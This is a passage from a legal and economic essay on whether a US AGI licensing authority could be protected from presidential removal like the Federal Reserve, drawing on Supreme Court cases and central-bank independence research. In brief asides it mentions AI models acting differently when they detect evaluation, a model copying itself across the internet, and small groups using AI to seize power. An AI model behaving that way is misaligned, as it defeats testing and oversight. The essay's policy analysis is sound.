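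The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, disagreed in 2019. *Appointment and Removal of Federal Reserve Bank Members of the Federal Open Market Committee* concluded that the procedures for choosing and removing these members are constitutional. The office also approved a bill that would have increased their authority. It accepted that the members are officers of the United States, but classed them as inferior officers. In its view, the Board is the head of a department and appoints the Reserve Bank presidents by approving their selection.

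Both steps are open to question. Approving somebody else's choice is not obviously the same as making an appointment, because the Board can refuse a candidate but cannot install its own. The presidents are also hard to call subordinates when they vote as the governors' equals. If four governors vote to raise interest rates but the other three and all five presidents vote against it, a majority of the Board loses, eight to four, because of the votes of its supposed subordinates. The Office's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the Board's other powers over the presidents, especially its power to remove them.

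The Board may remove a Reserve Bank's officers but must give them the cause in writing, and it is unclear whether this means the Board needs a good reason. If it does, two layers of protection separate the President from an official who helps set interest rates. The Court rejected such an arrangement for the accounting oversight board in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010). If the Board just has to explain its decision, the only layer is the governors' own protection from removal.

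Courts have never settled the matter. In *Melcher v. Federal Open Market Committee* (1986), a senator argued that the Reserve Bank presidents' votes violated the Appointments Clause. A district judge treated the presidents as private participants and upheld their votes, accepting that Congress could give private people a part in these decisions. The appeals court affirmed on other grounds. The Office of Legal Counsel later defended the same votes by treating the presidents as government officers.

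*Cook* did not resolve this either, because nobody had challenged the presidents' votes. The majority's description of them as "representatives of the private regional banks" fits the judge's view better than the Office's. That description may make the Court reluctant to disturb the Committee, but a new body whose private members voted on AI licenses would not have a century of practice behind it.

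### A corporation owned by the laboratories

Suppose Congress charters a Frontier AI Corporation. Companies that spend more than a set amount on training AI models may become members by buying its shares. The members elect six of its nine directors, and the President appoints the other three with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them at will. Each member pays the corporation 0.5% of what it spends on computing. If the members together spend $100 billion a year on computing, the corporation receives $500 million a year without asking Congress for money. It runs a secure data center, builds models for safety research and tests any model that a member submits.

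The best argument for this design is that it takes no power from the President. The corporation manages its own computers, models and money, and it cannot give anyone an order. Hamilton defended the First Bank in the same way, arguing that its rules would "essentially resemble the rules of a private mercantile partnership". The Supreme Court did not rule out chartered bodies of this kind in *Slaughter*.

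Modern tests for who counts as a federal officer support the argument. Under the Justice Department's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), an officer must hold a continuing position that is part of the federal government and must exercise significant authority under federal law. A director elected by AI companies to oversee a private data center would meet neither condition. The President could not dismiss her, just as he could not dismiss a director of Microsoft, so she would not need for-cause protection or the Fed exception.

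The laboratories could do much of this without Congress. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety research. Competitors that agree to delay their products risk being sued for restricting competition, but a federal charter could add an exemption from antitrust law. The corporation could then require its members to accept its decisions about whether a model was safe enough to release.

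Even then, the corporation would bind only those who had agreed to join. A laboratory that disliked a decision could give up its shares and release the model anyway, unless it had signed a contract that still applied after it left. A national bank does not have that choice, because Congress requires it to belong to the Federal Reserve System. To bind AI developers in the same way, Congress would have to make membership compulsory or forbid nonmembers to train powerful models without the corporation's consent.

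### When the corporation can bind outsiders

If Congress took the second course, a start-up that owns no shares would need a certificate from a board elected mostly by its larger competitors. If the corporation refused to issue one, it would be carrying out an act of Congress against a private company, which is executive power under *Slaughter*, and Hamilton's argument would no longer apply. A court would then have to decide whether the corporation is part of the government, and either answer would create legal problems for the corporation.

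Congress cannot decide whether a corporation is part of the government for constitutional purposes just by declaring that it is not. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, for refusing to display his political billboard. The First Amendment restrains only the government, and Amtrak's statute declared that it was not a government agency. The Supreme Court held that this declaration could determine which statutes applied to Amtrak, but not whether the Constitution did. Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it by special law to pursue government goals and had given the government permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

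The Court extended this reasoning to the separation of powers in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Congress had given Amtrak a role in writing punctuality standards that affected the freight railroads whose tracks it used. The freight companies argued Congress had given regulatory power to a private competitor. The Court held that Amtrak was a governmental body for this purpose too, because the government owned most of its stock, the President chose nearly all its directors, and Congress set its goals and paid a large share of its costs.

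The AI corporation has few of these features. Private companies own it, fund it and elect two-thirds of its board, so it looks private under the factors in the Amtrak cases. Its certificates would be the main reason to consider it governmental.

If a court did treat the corporation as part of the government, the six elected directors would violate the Appointments Clause, because they would have significant authority and shareholders cannot appoint federal officers. *Buckley* involved a similar defect, since congressional leaders had chosen four of the Federal Election Commission's six voting members. Under the Court's distinction in that case between informing and enforcing, the AI corporation's directors could test models but not block them.

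The Justice Department has defined a federal office in slightly different ways. In *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), it treated any continuing position with delegated sovereign power as a federal office. Under that definition, the power to refuse certificates would be enough to make the directors' election invalid. The 2025 test also requires the position to be part of the federal government, so a court following it would first have to apply the Amtrak cases.

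The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* explains that Congress can respond to a defective appointment by changing how the position is filled, removing the powers that make its holder an officer, or waiting for the courts to rule. For the AI corporation, the first option would end the laboratories' right to choose directors, and the second would end the corporation's power over outsiders. Congress could try a version of the Reserve Bank procedure, in which the laboratories select directors and the Secretary of Commerce approves them. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2019 reasoning would support this if the directors were inferior officers. But inferior officers need a superior, and the directors' superior would be the Secretary, whom the President can fire.

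The accounting oversight board in *Free Enterprise Fund* is the closest modern model. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, as a private nonprofit corporation that paid private-sector salaries and drew income from fees on publicly traded companies. The board registered and inspected those companies' auditors, wrote standards and imposed penalties. A small Nevada accounting firm challenged the board after receiving a critical inspection report. Both sides agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes and that its members were officers, so its corporate form gave them no protection in the removal dispute. The Court struck down the limits on removing the members but left the board and its powers in place.

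The Securities and Exchange Commission, not the firms the board regulated, appointed all the oversight board's members. The laboratories, by contrast, control the AI corporation's board, which gives the corporation a better claim to be private but also creates a separate problem.

### If the corporation is private

The Supreme Court has long been hostile to letting businesses regulate their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), it struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. It called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules had interests opposed to those of the companies that had to obey them. The start-up could make the same complaint, because each certificate the board refused would keep a rival of the laboratories out of the market.

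Even classifying an entity as part of the government might not remove this objection. After the Supreme Court sent the 2015 Amtrak case back, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress had violated due process by giving a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors. The court later removed a provision for binding arbitration and upheld the power to write standards, because Amtrak could no longer impose them without a government agency's agreement.

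Private bodies can help regulate if a public agency keeps control. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Company v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided whether to accept them. It applied the same principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where a private company calculated how much money a telephone and internet subsidy program needed. The Court found no unlawful delegation, because the company only advised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which made the decisions.

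The most relevant recent dispute concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit write national safety and anti-doping rules for racehorses, under the FTC's supervision. A federal appeals court struck the scheme down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the substance of the rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power, and several appeals courts accepted the revised rulemaking arrangement. They disagreed, however, about letting the nonprofit investigate and penalize people before the FTC reviewed its decisions. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, without saying which of them was right.

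A careful Congress would therefore let the AI corporation recommend rules and certificates but leave the final decision to a public agency. That would probably satisfy the cases on private delegation. But the agency would exercise executive power, so the President could fire its leaders and thereby get a certificate granted or refused over the corporation's objections. The racing body is already in this position, since *Slaughter* put its supervisor under the President's control.

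The Fed's design has the same problem. The Board writes the rules, and Reserve Bank examiners inspect banks on its behalf. The private institutions therefore work under a public one, as the delegation cases require, and the Board's members need the special exception of *Cook* to keep their protection from removal. If Congress set up a system of AI regulation on the same plan, with a public board above a corporation owned by the laboratories, that board would be a licensing body, and its members would have no more protection than if the corporation did not exist.

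### Two recent tests

Since 2025, courts have considered the President's power over two nonprofit corporations that Congress created and that regulate nobody. Both resemble the AI corporation as it was before it could issue certificates, except that Presidents appointed most or all of their directors.

Congress established the US Institute of Peace in 1984 to study conflicts, train mediators and support peace efforts abroad. By statute, the President appoints twelve of its fifteen board members, with the Senate's consent, and may remove them only on limited grounds. In March 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most of the board and took over the Institute's headquarters. Judge Beryl Howell ruled in May that the dismissals were unlawful because the Institute exercised no executive power.

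The appeals court in Washington suspended her ruling the next month, which put the administration back in control of the Institute during the appeal. The judges thought the Institute probably did exercise executive power, because its work abroad was part of the country's foreign relations. Their order did not finally decide the Institute's status.

If that reasoning survives, lacking the power to give orders will not always protect a body from presidential removal. The AI corporation could test American models at home with little risk, but negotiating safety standards with foreign governments on behalf of the United States would be riskier. Its defenders could still point out that private companies, not the President, chose most of its board.

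The Corporation for Public Broadcasting distributed federal money to public radio and television stations. In 1967 Congress declared that the corporation would not be a government agency. Congress let the President appoint its directors with the Senate's consent, but did not specify when he could remove them. In April 2025 Trump tried to dismiss three of the five serving directors. They sued, and the board changed its bylaws so that removing a director required the votes of two thirds of the others.

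In June, Judge Randolph Moss denied the directors a preliminary injunction because they had not shown that they would probably win or would suffer irreparable harm without one. The ruling did not settle whether the President could remove them, and they stayed in their seats. The Justice Department sued them in July.

Congress then made the dispute largely irrelevant by canceling about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the corporation. The corporation began to shut down in August, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

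The AI corporation's fees would make it less vulnerable to such a cut, but it would depend on the laboratories instead. If six members paid equal shares, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. Directors deciding whether to publish a damaging test result would know which member might leave, and that member would have helped elect them.

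## Whether the reasons for central bank independence apply to AGI

Even if neither history nor a partly private structure brings an AGI authority within the Fed exception, its supporters can still argue that the reasons for the exception apply to it. Politicians like low interest rates before an election and can leave the inflation to their successors. They may also like powerful AI models to be released early and leave others to deal with the harm. This argument raises two easily confused questions, whether Congress would be wise to protect an AGI authority from the President and whether a court that thought so could uphold the protection for that reason.

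### Good reasons and legal grounds

Slaughter's lawyers defended their reasonableness test by arguing that an agency like the FTC must be free from the suspicion of partisan direction. The Supreme Court replied that if impartiality matters so much, it is hard to see why the President should have any say in dismissals at all. In its view, because these officials use the President's power, it is irrelevant whether protecting them is wise. It added that it does not let Congress intrude on the courts' powers either. Evidence that an independent AGI authority would prevent disasters would therefore not make its for-cause clause constitutional.

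*Cook* nevertheless includes many policy arguments. The Supreme Court explained that the Continental Congress had to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to someone else. It also warned that governments often prefer "ephemeral short-term gains over long-term growth". Justice Thomas called such points "ultimately arguments against the Constitution". The majority answered that the founders had acted on these points when they chartered the First Bank. The policy arguments could therefore help an AGI authority only if a court first stated the principle behind the banks broadly enough to cover more than money.

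Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson considered policy arguments when weighing the public interest, which is part of a court's decision on whether a dismissed official stays in office during her lawsuit. Jackson relied on a brief from former Treasury Secretaries, who argued that good monetary policy requires a commitment to goals that are often unpopular. A dismissed AI regulator could offer similar evidence from computer scientists, but it would be of limited use. She would also have to show that she was likely to win, and after *Slaughter* a licensing body's leader probably could not.

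Justice Kavanaugh also worried about consequences, and would not risk destabilizing the economy to think longer about a question he regarded as settled. His argument depends on people already relying on the institution. Nobody yet relies on an AGI authority, so a ruling against its for-cause removal clause in its first year would disrupt very little.

The policy case therefore matters mainly to Congress, which must decide whether independence is worth seeking at all.

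### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott gave the classic account of why a government may break a promise that it was right to make. A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is best now but will no longer look best when the time comes to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defenses there. If people build anyway, the cheapest option is to protect the houses. People can foresee this, so they build.

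This can happen even if the politicians are not selfish. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) notes that the result was surprising because the problem arises even in a society of identical households with no conflicting goals.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, studied a policymaker who can create unexpected inflation after the public has formed its expectations. The policymaker wants to make the following loss as small as possible:

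L = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages and prices. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation. If prices rise faster than workers and firms expected, labor becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire and produce more. The numbers a and b are the weights on the two effects.

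Suppose that a = 1 and b = 4. Once people have signed their contracts, πᵉ is fixed. Another point of inflation then adds aπ to the loss and subtracts b, so the policymaker raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a = 4%. Workers and firms can work this out in advance, so they expect 4%. Nobody is surprised, and output does not rise. The loss is ½ × 4² = 8. If the policymaker could credibly commit to zero inflation, output would be the same and the loss would be 0.

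The table gives the loss in each of the four possible cases.

| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual inflation is 0% | 0 | 16 |
| Actual inflation is 4% | −8 | 8 |

The policymaker does better by choosing 4% inflation, whatever people expect. If people trust a promise of zero, breaking it lowers the loss from 0 to −8, because the surprise raises output. If they do not trust it, keeping it causes a recession and a loss of 16, so even a sincere promise fails.

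Reputation can help. Barro and Gordon showed that a policymaker who deals with the public repeatedly may keep inflation low to preserve its trust, although less reliably if he cares little about the future. Suppose that people who have been deceived expect 4% inflation for one period and then trust him again. If q is the weight he gives to the next period relative to the present one, the lowest inflation rate he can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q). This is about 0.2% if q = 0.9, about 1.3% if q = 0.5, and 4% if he ignores the future (q = 0).

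Another solution is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, as Kenneth Rogoff proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). If the banker gives inflation four times the usual weight, she chooses 1% inflation instead of 4%, and society's loss falls from 8 to 0.5. But, as Rogoff recognized, she will do too little when an unexpected shock throws people out of work.

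But this works only if the central banker keeps her job. Bennett McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objected that delegation moves the problem without solving it, because the government can break its promise to leave the central bank alone. If the President could fire the banker at will, he could wait until people had signed their contracts and then replace her. People would foresee that too, and expect 4% inflation. For-cause protection makes the promise harder to break, since the President would need a genuine cause or have to persuade Congress to change the law.

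### What independence has done for inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) scored the independence of central banks in sixteen rich countries and compared the scores with each country's economic record from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and 7.6% and 8.5% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence had no visible connection with growth or unemployment, so countries seemed to get lower inflation without slower growth or higher unemployment.

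That correlation among sixteen countries has other possible explanations. Adam Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that countries with a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation get both low inflation and an independent central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, found that independence explained little once they controlled for other factors, such as openness to trade and past inflation.

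Legal protection may also differ from protection in practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992), covers 72 countries. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. Among developing countries, inflation was higher where governments replaced the head of the central bank more often. That finding is more relevant to a debate about removal, although high inflation may itself cause central bank heads to lose their jobs.

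Britain allows a before-and-after comparison because its government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997. *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson, 2010) used bond prices to infer what investors expected inflation to be many years ahead. Before 1997, ordinary economic news moved those expectations. Afterwards it largely stopped doing so, as one would expect if investors had come to believe the promise of low inflation. But this is only one country, and the reform also changed how the Bank explained its decisions.

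In Turkey, by contrast, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last of them two days after an interest rate increase. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine also raised prices, so the dismissals cannot account for all of the inflation.

For the United States, Thomas Drechsel (2024) studied pressure directly in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*. Using presidential records, he counted more than 800 personal contacts between Presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Because a meeting may have an innocent purpose, Drechsel relied on the record of Nixon pressing Fed chairman Arthur Burns for easier money before the 1972 election to separate pressure from other causes. He estimated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's,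 kept up for six months, raises the price level by more than 8% without increasing output. The size of that estimate depends heavily on one President and on a decade that also had oil shocks and price controls.

Public attacks seem to have had smaller effects. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (2019), Francesco Bianchi, Thilo Kind and Howard Kung looked at financial markets in the minutes around Trump's first-term tweets criticizing the Fed. Investors lowered their interest rate forecasts slightly after each tweet, and by roughly a tenth of a percentage point in total. Other news is unlikely to have caused the change in such a short window. But the study measures what investors expected, not what the Fed did.

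Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that political control raises inflation, though none isolates the effect of a for-cause clause. There is no similar evidence for AI regulation, because no country has run an independent licensing body for frontier models long enough to allow a comparison.

### Building the same argument for AGI

The flood plain example is closer to AI licensing than the inflation example is. Suppose a company can train a model carelessly or spend an extra $3 billion to make it safer. Either model would bring benefits worth $10 billion, but the expected harm would be $6 billion from the careless model and $1 billion from the careful one. The government announces that it will license only careful models, and the company trains a careless one anyway. By then, refusing the license would mean forgoing a net benefit of $4 billion, so the government grants it. If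 the company had believed the threat, it would have trained the careful model, and society would have gained $6 billion after subtracting $1 billion in expected harm and $3 billion in safety costs.

Companies would take more care if a licensing body were known to refuse carelessly built models whatever the cost, and the body would rarely have to refuse one. They would have less reason to fear a refusal if the President could dismiss the body's members as soon as an expensive model was ready.

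If the careless model's expected harm were much greater, say $50 billion, refusing the license would be the right decision both before and after training, so a sensible government would keep its promise without help. Leaders who cared only about the next election might still grant the license, but that would be short-sightedness rather than time inconsistency. The economists' result therefore applies most directly to moderate risks. For catastrophic risks, the case for independence depends on how badly elected leaders neglect the future.

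Political leaders would often gain from the early release of a new model, since it can bring investment, higher share prices and military advantages while they are still in office. But not all voters want fast releases. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. After a serious accident, a President might gain more from banning a useful model than from permitting a dangerous one. Pressure on central banks is much more predictable, because politicians nearly always want easier money. Rogoff could therefore recommend a central banker who leans toward tighter money, but it is unclear which way an AI regulator should lean.

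Some harms may also come quickly. Mass unemployment or a gradual loss of human control could take years to appear, long after the President who allowed the release had left office. But a model could help criminals break into hospitals' computers within weeks, and voters would know who was in charge, so an elected leader has good reason to be careful about harms like this.

The doubt that promises will be kept has more support. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Companies have trouble keeping commitments too. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to controlling AI smarter than people, but Fortune reported the next year, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible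 never received it. Reputation is also a weaker remedy here than it is for inflation. People who have been deceived about prices can withdraw their trust afterward, but withdrawing it after an irreversible disaster would be too late.

Even so, Congress could constrain an unreliable government without an independent agency by writing the limits into a statute, which a President cannot revoke by himself.

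OpenAI's nonprofit board is the closest private test of whether an insulated body can keep promises that politicians break, and the result is discouraging. The board was set up to put the company's mission above its profits, and investors could not remove its members. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board was leaving. The board's formal powers were secure, but it depended on employees who could quit. A federal regulator could not lose its authority that way, although it would depend on the same small group of companies for technical knowledge, and its protection from presidential removal would not limit the industry's influence.

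An independent regulator may also be too cautious, because everyone will know whose mistake it was if a model it approves causes a disaster, while patients will never find out that a model it delayed would have helped to cure their disease. Economists have long made this criticism of drug regulation. One advantage of letting the President dismiss the regulator is that he can correct this bias when he hears complaints about delay.

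### Where AGI differs from money

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished between choosing a goal and choosing the means of reaching it. Congress has given the Fed its broad goals, and the Fed has used a 2% inflation target since 2012. Its independence lies mostly in choosing how to meet those goals. AI has no comparable target. Under a statute requiring it to keep AI "safe", an authority would have to decide how many job losses, deaths or months of delay are acceptable, which are choices about goals.

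Congress might borrow a method from nuclear regulation. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that, for people living near a reactor, the risk of being killed promptly by an accident there should be no more than a thousandth of their risk of being killed by all other accidents. An AI statute could set a similar ceiling, but the risk would be harder to estimate. The commission could use the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes, while nobody has equally good data on how often an AI system will deceive its operators, or how much its advice would help somebody trying to make a weapon.

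Poor measurement also makes it harder to judge the regulator. The government publishes inflation figures every month, so the public can see whether the Fed is missing its target. AI tests are less dependable, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model could tell which was the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. And if a regulator refuses a license and no disaster follows, nobody learns whether the model was dangerous.

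Security concerns make independence even harder to defend. The President already has constitutional powers in this field, and there is also a practical argument for putting one person in charge. *Slaughter* cites Alexander Hamilton's view that a single executive can act with secrecy and speed, and George Washington's complaint about delays caused by congressional committees in the Revolutionary War. A board that needed a majority vote might respond too slowly to a model that was copying itself across the internet. The United States also controls its own currency but not AI development abroad. If a rival country's laboratories are close behind, a firm promise by the United States to wait may let them go first. An agreement with that country could solve the problem, but the President would have to negotiate it and would want to be sure the AGI authority would carry it out.

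The largest difference may be the amount of power involved. The Fed's committee normally meets eight times a year and can reverse a mistake on interest rates at the next meeting. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall every copy. The head of a public AGI project might control systems that could do the work of much of the government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a small group with exclusive access to such systems could use them to seize power, since it would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. They want to spread control among several institutions. Their concern applies equally to giving sole control of the most advanced AI to a President or to a board that voters cannot remove.

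### Whom to blame

The majority in *Slaughter* would object to an independent AGI authority even if it made good decisions. In the majority's view, the premise of American government is that voters should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly. It quotes Hamilton's warning that when several people share executive power, they accuse one another and the public cannot tell who was responsible. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, Charles Pinckney expected an able council to obstruct the President and a weak one to let him "shelter himself under their sanction".

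Pinckney's second possibility is a real risk for AI. Suppose a board licenses a model that later disables part of the electricity grid. If the President could not have dismissed the board's members over the decision, he can say that it was theirs. The members may blame the developer for hiding test results, and members of Congress may blame the board. Voters cannot remove the board at an election, and a new President would have to wait for the members' terms to end. With 14-year terms like those of the Fed's governors, some of the members responsible could remain in office through two or three more presidential elections.

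Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution values stability and impartial administration as well as accountability, and that the majority gave the first two no weight. She cited Justice Joseph Story, who feared in the 1830s that officials removable at will would become "mere tools and creatures of the president", and that honorable people would refuse to serve. She added that companies and ordinary citizens plan on the expectation that some government decisions will depend on expertise and law instead of political favor. An AI developer deciding whether to spend billions on training would presumably want assurance that the licensing standard will survive the next election.

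She also thought the majority exaggerated how far officials protected from removal escape control. Presidents choose the chair and can influence an agency's budget, and the FTC's priorities changed noticeably between administrations while its members were still protected. By the same reasoning, a President could steer an AGI authority a good deal without being able to fire anyone over a single license. This argument is persuasive about the FTC but less reassuring where one license may have irreversible results, because gradual influence would come too late.

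In his concurrence, Justice Gorsuch gives a cautionary example about expertise. Early supporters of independent agencies wanted neutral specialists, but William Humphrey, the commissioner whose dismissal led to the 1935 ruling, was a former congressman with ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. The people who understand frontier AI best have mostly worked for its developers, and many own shares in them. A for-cause clause could make an expert with a conflict of interest as hard to remove as an impartial one.

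Finally, Sotomayor called the Court the "least competent branch" to weigh these considerations and would leave the choice to Congress and the President. Someone who doubts that an AGI authority should be independent could still agree with her about who should decide.

### What people have asked for

*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known comparison of AI governance with financial institutions. It proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board modeled on the international Financial Stability Board, where officials from different countries coordinate their supervision of banks and markets. The new board's job would be to anticipate and contain AI crises that cross borders. The analogy is with what financial authorities do and does not depend on whether a President can dismiss their members.

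In these proposals, "independent" often means independent of the industry rather than of the President. The safeguards that Hawley and Blumenthal spelled out for their independent licensing body were conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, meant to keep the industry from capturing it. Those rules would be valid even if the President could fire the body's head at will. A sponsor who mainly fears the companies therefore needs the Fed exception much less than one who fears the President.

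Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI, has a concern closer to that of the central bankers. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he suggests creating a network of nonprofit laboratories to study defenses against dangerous AI. He would keep them at some distance from both governments and companies, partly because he worries that a government could use such AI to keep itself in power. His proposal would require more than a for-cause removal clause, since the laboratories would be outside the executive branch.

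Opponents of a new regulator usually attack its powers before its independence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that requiring official approval in advance would slow useful innovation. He prefers existing laws, courts and voluntary standards. By his reasoning, a licensing body protected from presidential control would be even worse, because a later administration would find it harder to loosen the rules.

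In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), Alan Blinder, who had just served as the Fed's vice chairman, suggested that the usual reasons for the Fed's independence also apply to tax policy, which is technical, takes years to have its full effect and tempts politicians to think of the next election. He proposed that independent experts might design the details of taxation while elected politicians set the broad aims. The same three reasons apply to AI licensing about as well as they do to taxation.

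Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, is much stricter. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he would insulate an agency from politics only if legislators can state its goal clearly, the public's preferences are settled, and there is a real commitment problem. The agency's tools must also be likely to work, and it must not make large choices about who wins and who loses. A general licensing body for AGI arguably meets the commitment condition but fails most of the others. An evaluation institute assigned to measure a few specified dangers, such as a model's ability to help make a nerve agent, would do considerably better, because Congress would already have decided what it should look for.

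## What Congress could still do if the exception does not apply

If an AGI authority does not qualify for the Fed exception, a court will probably strike down its for-cause removal clause and leave its powers with officials the President can fire. That outcome depends on severability, or whether the rest of a statute can stand after a court removes an invalid part.

### Losing the clause and keeping the powers

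In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Nevada accounting firm argued that the auditors' oversight board could not operate at all. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the rest of the statute could work without the removal limits and it saw no sign that Congress would have preferred no board. In *Seila Law*, seven justices likewise kept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in place by striking only the removal limit. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch would only have refused to enforce the Bureau's demand for documents, leaving the statute as it was.

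The dissenters in *Slaughter* quoted a 1941 study which found that nobody had ever proposed an FTC without independence. The majority answered in footnote 3 that such evidence matters only for severability, and that the dissenters could press the point in a case that raised it. A developer refused a permit could therefore quote an AGI statute's sponsors to argue that Congress would never have given such powers to people the President could fire. Recent practice weighs against this argument. Even if the developer won it, the refusal might stand, because the Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* that a properly appointed official's decisions are not void merely because a statute unconstitutionally protected him from removal.

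### A clause that ends the powers

Congress could write into the statute that the authority's licensing powers lapse if a court holds that the President may dismiss its members at will. The Supreme Court applied a comparable fallback provision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). The budget law in that case provided that if courts rejected the Comptroller General's role, the spending cuts would go to a joint committee of Congress and take effect only through a joint resolution, which needs the President's signature. Within weeks of the ruling, Congress used this procedure to reaffirm the year's cuts. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), three justices wrote that courts should follow an explicit clause on severability except in extraordinary circumstances.

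A lapse clause would give a President who wants to control AI licensing a reason not to remove the members, since he would lose the powers if he won the case. It would also address Gorsuch's warning that powers are hard to take back, because Congress would not need to pass a second law that the President could veto.

But a President who opposed AI regulation could use the same clause to end the licensing system without a vote in Congress, by firing one commissioner and defending the dismissal in court. Developers would have a similar reason to sue. The system might also lapse while several powerful models were awaiting a decision and no other agency could stop their release.

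The government might object that the clause punishes the President for using a constitutional power. Congress could reply that he has no constitutional right to an AI licensing system, so it may create one on whatever terms it likes. That reply is stronger if only a final court judgment triggers the lapse, because the clause is then just guidance to judges on what Congress wants if part of the law is held invalid. If each dismissal triggered the lapse, the clause would look more like a restriction on removal. No court has ruled on such a clause since *Slaughter*.

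Congress could reduce the danger by having the licensing body become an evaluation institute rather than lose all its powers, or by delaying the lapse for a year. A simpler solution is an expiry date, which does not involve removal. If the powers ended every five years unless Congress renewed them, either chamber could take them back by refusing to vote for renewal. Congress already sets such dates for some surveillance powers.

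### A body that works for Congress

Congress could also give the body no executive power. Only five justices joined Part III-B of *Slaughter*, which accepts such bodies. But Thomas, the sixth justice in the majority, did join an earlier passage that lets Congress create agencies to assist with its own functions, so all six support that much.

In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Court held that Federal Election Commission members chosen by congressional leaders could not enforce the law, but could investigate and inform. Congress may therefore choose the head of an AI institute itself, as long as the institute only investigates and informs. It already does this with the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore appoint the director, and either chamber can remove him by resolution.

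Under *Bowsher*, an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The case concerned the Comptroller General, who had a 15-year term and whom Congress could remove by joint resolution for causes such as neglect of duty, though it had never done so. If Congress gave its own AI institute the power to block a model, it would therefore face this constitutional objection as well as the one in *Slaughter*.

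The current test case began in May 2025, when the US Copyright Office reported that some uses of copyrighted works to train AI models would probably require a license. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, runs the office, which is part of the Library of Congress. CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* reports that she was dismissed a day later. President Trump had just removed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Perlmutter sued, but Hayden did not.

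A district judge refused to reinstate Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights. Publishers Weekly's *On Appeal, Copyright Chief Shira Perlmutter Keeps Her Job* (2025) reports that the D.C. Circuit reversed him, finding her removal probably unlawful because only a Senate-confirmed Librarian of Congress may dismiss the Register. Judge Florence Pan, writing for two of the three judges, treated Perlmutter as an adviser to Congress and compared her dismissal to a President trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk.

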